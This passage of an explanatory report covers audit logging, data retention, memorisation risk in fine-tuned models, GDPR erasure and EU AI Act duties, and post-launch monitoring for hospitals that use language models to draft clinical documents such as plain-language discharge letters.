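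Hospitals can keep a more useful record by storing the sources for each answer. Sugihara and colleagues describe *evidence linking*, in which the software stores the exact place in the source text for each extracted fact. Under each answer, the Brussels service lists the documents it consulted, which doctors can open. A link does not prove that the model used the passage, but it lets a doctor quickly check whether the answer is right.

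An investigator can also delete a sentence from the input, run the model several times and see whether the answer changes. This works with both hosted and local models, as long as the same version is still available. For most hospitals, the main benefit of having the weights is that nobody else can retire the model.

### A log entry, field by field

The entry below is for the heart-failure patient's plain-language letter.

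| Field | Example | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Entry number and time | 48,213; 5 June 2026, 10:42 | A gap in the numbers shows that somebody deleted an entry |
| User | The doctor's own staff number | Who saw the data |
| Patient and stay | Hospital number, admission number | Finding everyone who used the tool on this patient |
| Purpose | Plain-language discharge letter | Whether the user had a reason |
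| Source documents | Discharge letter, version 3 | What the model read |
| Prompt template | Version 7 | What the software asked for |
| Model | Hosted: dated version and the provider's request number. Local: hash of the weights and version of the software | What produced the answer |
| Settings | Temperature, seed, length limit | Running the request again |
| Outside connections | None, or each tool and query | Whether data went anywhere else |
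| Answer | The draft, or a link to it | What the doctor received |
| Doctor's action | Changed two sentences, signed at 10:51 | What reached the patient |

HIPAA does not list these fields. The rule, reproduced in eCFR's *Technical safeguards*, requires mechanisms that "record and examine activity" in systems that hold electronic patient data. It also requires a unique name or number for each user, which rules out a shared ward login. According to HHS, each organisation decides what to log and how often to review it through its own risk analysis. But it must review the logs, and HHS calls regular review "imperative". The provider of a hosted model has the same duty for its own systems.

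The GDPR doesn't list the fields an audit log must contain, but it requires the hospital to secure the data and to be able to demonstrate that it complies, which is hard without a log. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held, in a case about a Finnish bank, that people may learn when and why somebody consulted their data, though not normally the employees' names. A hospital that doesn't record the purpose of each request to the model would struggle to give patients this information.

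### The log as a new store of patient data

If the Ohio hospital kept every prompt and answer for six years, it would hold second copies of 438,000 letters outside the protections of the record system. American hospitals often use six years as a reference point because of the rule in eCFR's *Policies and procedures and documentation requirements* (2003). That rule covers written policies and any action that the Security Rule requires an organisation to document. It does not explicitly cover raw logs, so a hospital's lawyers have to decide whether it applies to them.

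In Europe, the GDPR favours shorter retention because it forbids keeping personal data for longer than its purpose requires. Bonn's 30-day limit on stored chats is sensible for privacy, but many errors are found later than that.

A hospital can ease this conflict by keeping two records. The access record lists the user, patient number, time, purpose and version numbers but contains no medical text, and the hospital can keep it for years. The text record contains the prompts and drafts, which the software deletes after about 30 days. An investigator can still rebuild a prompt from the version numbers, because the discharge letter and prompt template are stored elsewhere.

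The access record can also hold a hash of the original prompt, to confirm that the rebuilt prompt is identical. The software should calculate this hash with a secret key, because otherwise somebody could guess at a short text until one guess matched. The hospital should also keep a link to the signed letter and a note of what the doctor changed, since the unedited draft will be gone. Even without medical text, an access record can reveal that somebody was a psychiatric patient, so few people should be able to open it.

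Deletion rules often miss copies. For example, a 30-day limit on chats achieves little if nightly backups keep them for a year. Griot and colleagues write that the Brussels application keeps no persistent data outside its session, but its chat page has a history panel, and the team later sorted five months of conversations by topic. A hospital that copies the design should find out where the conversations are stored and who deletes them.

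#### Logs and employees

Any log that identifies users can show which doctors use the tool most, how late they work and how many answers they accept unread. The Bonn works council's ban on usage statistics guards against that. Promising to keep no named log would go too far, because the hospital could not then investigate an employee suspected of snooping.

The hospital and its works council can agree on how log entries that name staff may be used. For example, the privacy officer could open them only after a complaint or an automatic alert, with a member of the works council informed each time. Managers would receive only totals, such as requests per hour, which are enough for planning capacity. Nowak and colleagues reported their pilot's load this way. The hospital should settle this before launch, because staff will be less willing to trust a log they discover afterwards.

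### Models trained on patient records

A model fine-tuned on patient records may memorise some of the text, which makes the model another possible store of patient data. In 2021, Carlini and colleagues recovered hundreds of passages of training text from GPT-2, including people's names and phone numbers. In 2023, Nasr and colleagues extracted more than 10,000 such passages from ChatGPT for about $200.

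There is less evidence from clinical models, but it is more reassuring. In 2021, Lehman and colleagues trained BERT, a small model that fills in missing words, on notes from the MIMIC hospital database, after adding invented patient names. Simple attacks could not meaningfully recover the names or link them to illnesses. But BERT does not write long passages, and the team warned that better attacks might succeed, so the result is weak evidence about a modern model that a hospital has trained on its own letters.

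A fine-tuned model also does not enforce access rules. The record system can stop a nurse from opening a particular chart, but anything the model has memorised is available to everyone who can use the model.

#### Whether the model is itself personal data

The European Data Protection Board held in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (December 2024) that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous, because information about people can remain "absorbed" in its parameters. The model counts as anonymous only if, for every person in the training data, it is very unlikely that anyone could extract that person's data directly from the model or that a user could obtain it through questions, even by accident.

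The hospital has to document the assessment, which has to consider every means that somebody is reasonably likely to use, including direct access to the weights if the model leaks. In a 2025 presentation, the EDPB's secretariat confirmed that the GDPR does not apply to an anonymised model but added that "the bar is high".

According to A&O Shearman's *EDPB publishes opinion on personal data processing relating to AI model development*, the opinion does not cover special-category data, which include health data. Hospitals should not rely on this exclusion, because whether somebody can be identified does not depend on the type of data, and regulators are unlikely to be more lenient with medical records. A hospital should treat its fine-tuned model as patient data, restricting access and not sending copies to other hospitals, until it has tested the model with extraction attacks. Similarly,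 PhysioNet asks researchers to share models trained on MIMIC only under the dataset's own terms.

The opinion also affects hospitals that only download a model. If the model still contains personal data, regulators will consider whether the hospital checked that the developer trained it lawfully. The check can be short for a low-risk use, but it should cover the source of the training data and any finding against the developer by a court or regulator.

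#### When a patient asks for deletion

The GDPR gives people a right to have their data erased, with exceptions. A hospital can usually refuse to erase the chart, because the law requires it to keep medical records for years. That requirement does not obviously cover a model trained on the chart. If the model is not anonymous, deleting the patient's letters from the training folder is not enough, because the weights stay the same.

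The reliable remedy is to retrain the model without that patient's data. This is often cheap, since a run like Emory's costs about a dollar. Like many teams, Mansuri and colleagues stored the results of fine-tuning in a small separate file, called an *adapter*, and left the original model unchanged. A hospital could delete the adapter, remove the patient's reports from the training data and train a new adapter overnight.

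Testing the new version costs far more because clinicians have to grade its answers, though a smaller check may be enough when only a few reports have changed. The hospital also needs a list of the patients in each training set, which is another sensitive record. The GDPR allows one month to respond to a request, or three for complex ones, so a hospital could collect requests and retrain once a quarter.

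The National Law Review notes that regulators may order an organisation to retrain a model or delete data that it processed unlawfully. Hospitals can avoid most of this problem by removing identifiers before training, as Emory did, or by not fine-tuning at all. If the software instead puts the relevant documents into the prompt each time, as in Brussels, a deleted document will not be used in later answers.

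### Deployer or provider under the EU's AI Act

In the AI Act, *provider* means an organisation or person that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and sells it or puts it into service under its own name. A *deployer* uses a system in its work. Most of the provider's duties concern *high-risk* systems, for which it must manage risks, write technical documentation and assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements. A deployer of a high-risk system must follow the instructions and assign people to oversee the system. It must also keep the system's logs for at least six months, unless other law, particularly on data protection, provides otherwise.

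Lawyers could reasonably question Bonn's classification as a deployer, because under the Act a model becomes a system only when somebody adds components such as a user interface, and the Bonn team added such components. The classification matters little for a tool that only helps with text, but much more for a high-risk tool, where a 30-day limit on logs would need a clear basis in data protection law.

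A deployer can also become a provider later by putting its own name on another company's system, modifying the system substantially, or repurposing it for a high-risk use (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*). For example, a hospital would become a provider if it bought a general chatbot and then used it to decide which emergency patients to see first.

Ordinary fine-tuning does not normally make a hospital the provider of the underlying general-purpose model. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, the fine-tuning generally has to use more than a third of the computing power that went into the original training, and Emory's short run on one card used far less. Fine-tuning a tool to make diagnoses could still count as a substantial modification of the system around the model.

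The dates changed this year. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported in June that the Council had given its final approval to an amendment that postpones the high-risk rules. The current dates, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, are:

- 2 August 2026 for most of the Act, including most transparency rules, which therefore already apply;
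- 2 December 2027 for the uses on the Act's own high-risk list, such as emergency triage;
- 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in products that other EU laws regulate, such as medical devices.

The effect of the 2028 date is less clear for a medical device that a hospital builds for itself, like the one in Brussels, because such devices can skip the outside assessment that partly determines whether a device is labeled high-risk. The Brussels team chose to follow the high-risk requirements anyway. Hospitals may have to wait some time for official technical standards, since only one of those for high-risk systems had appeared by October.

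### Watching the service after launch

Hospitals often plan to rely on users to report bad answers. In the Brussels pilot, 28 volunteers rated 47 of 815 answers, or 5.8%. After the tool opened to the whole hospital, the share of answers rated fell below 1%. Griot and colleagues think the volunteers were unusually keen and knew that the team was watching them. A lack of user reports after launch is therefore weak evidence about the quality of the answers.

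Clinicians do not reliably filter out bad advice. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* reports on a physician review of 1,469 patient visits at 16 clinics in Kenya, where a model commented on clinicians' notes in 2024. The model gave actively harmful advice in 115 visits (7.8%), and 67 of those recommendations ended up in the final notes. It also fully removed a risk from the clinician's own first notes in 118 visits, so it was not clearly harmful overall. Without the review, nobody would have known about the harmful advice or the removed risks.

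A hospital can run a smaller version of this review. Clinicians could check 100 random letters a month, at five minutes each. If 1% of letters contain a serious error, they would have a 63% chance of finding at least one in the first month and more than 99% within six months. If only one letter in a thousand does, the chance after six months is only about 45%. The checks would take 100 hours a year, or about $10,000 at the hourly rate used earlier, whether the model is hosted or local.

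New model versions require extra testing. In Brussels, the team tests a new model on medical exam questions and the hospital's own tasks. A group of experienced physicians then tries it in real work for a set period before everyone gets it.

Nobody outside the hospital watches a local service for misuse. Providers of hosted models scan for some kinds of abuse, such as attempts to write malicious software, but they would not notice a nurse asking about her former husband's test results. Under either arrangement, the hospital has to look for that kind of misuse itself. Without needing statistics on other users, it can set alerts for particular events, such as a request about a patient the user isn't treating or hundreds of requests from one account overnight.

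### A wrong letter found after six months

In December, the heart-failure patient brings her plain-language letter to a clinic. It tells her to take her diuretic, the drug that removes excess fluid, twice a day, but the discharge letter in her chart lists it as once a day. The hospital wants to know what went wrong and whether other patients have the same problem.

The access record shows that her doctor requested the letter at 10:42 on 5 June, from version 3 of the discharge letter. The record system shows that a pharmacist corrected the dose at 11:05, creating version 4. The model had rewritten version 3 accurately, but nobody requested a new plain-language letter after the correction. The hospital can search its log for every plain-language letter whose source changed afterwards and contact those patients. This search doesn't require explaining the model's behaviour, and it works equally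 well with a hosted model.

If instead version 3 already had the right dose, the investigators would run the same request perhaps 100 times on the same model. If the mistake came back in several runs, they would check other letters with similar drug instructions. If it never came back, they still could not rule out the model as the cause, because a rare error may not show up in 100 runs. This test requires the old model, and a hosted version from June may be gone by December.

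A hospital that runs a model on its own server, but whose only record is chats kept for 30 days, would be worse placed for an audit than one that uses a hosted model and keeps a good log. The first hospital would have the signed letter and perhaps the model, but not the version of the discharge letter that the model was given.

| Arrangement | Who saw the letter | Which model and prompt | Running it again in December |
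|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot on the doctor's personal account | The hospital has to ask the doctor, and can't see the provider's side | Whatever remains in her chat history | Unlikely, since the chatbot's model has probably changed |
| Provider's API, zero data retention | Hospital's log; the provider kept no text for its staff to open | Hospital's log only | Only if the provider still offers that version |
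| Provider's API or cloud-hosted model, 30-day retention | Hospital's log, plus whatever the company will disclose about its own staff | Hospital's log; the company normally deleted its copy in July | Only if the company still offers that version |
| Open-weight model on a rented machine | Hospital's log, and the cloud company's records of who managed the machine | Hospital's log and the hash of the weights | Yes, if the hospital kept the model file and the software |
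| On-premises model | Hospital's log, including its administrators if it recorded them | Hospital's log and the hash of the weights | Yes, if the hospital kept the model file and the software |
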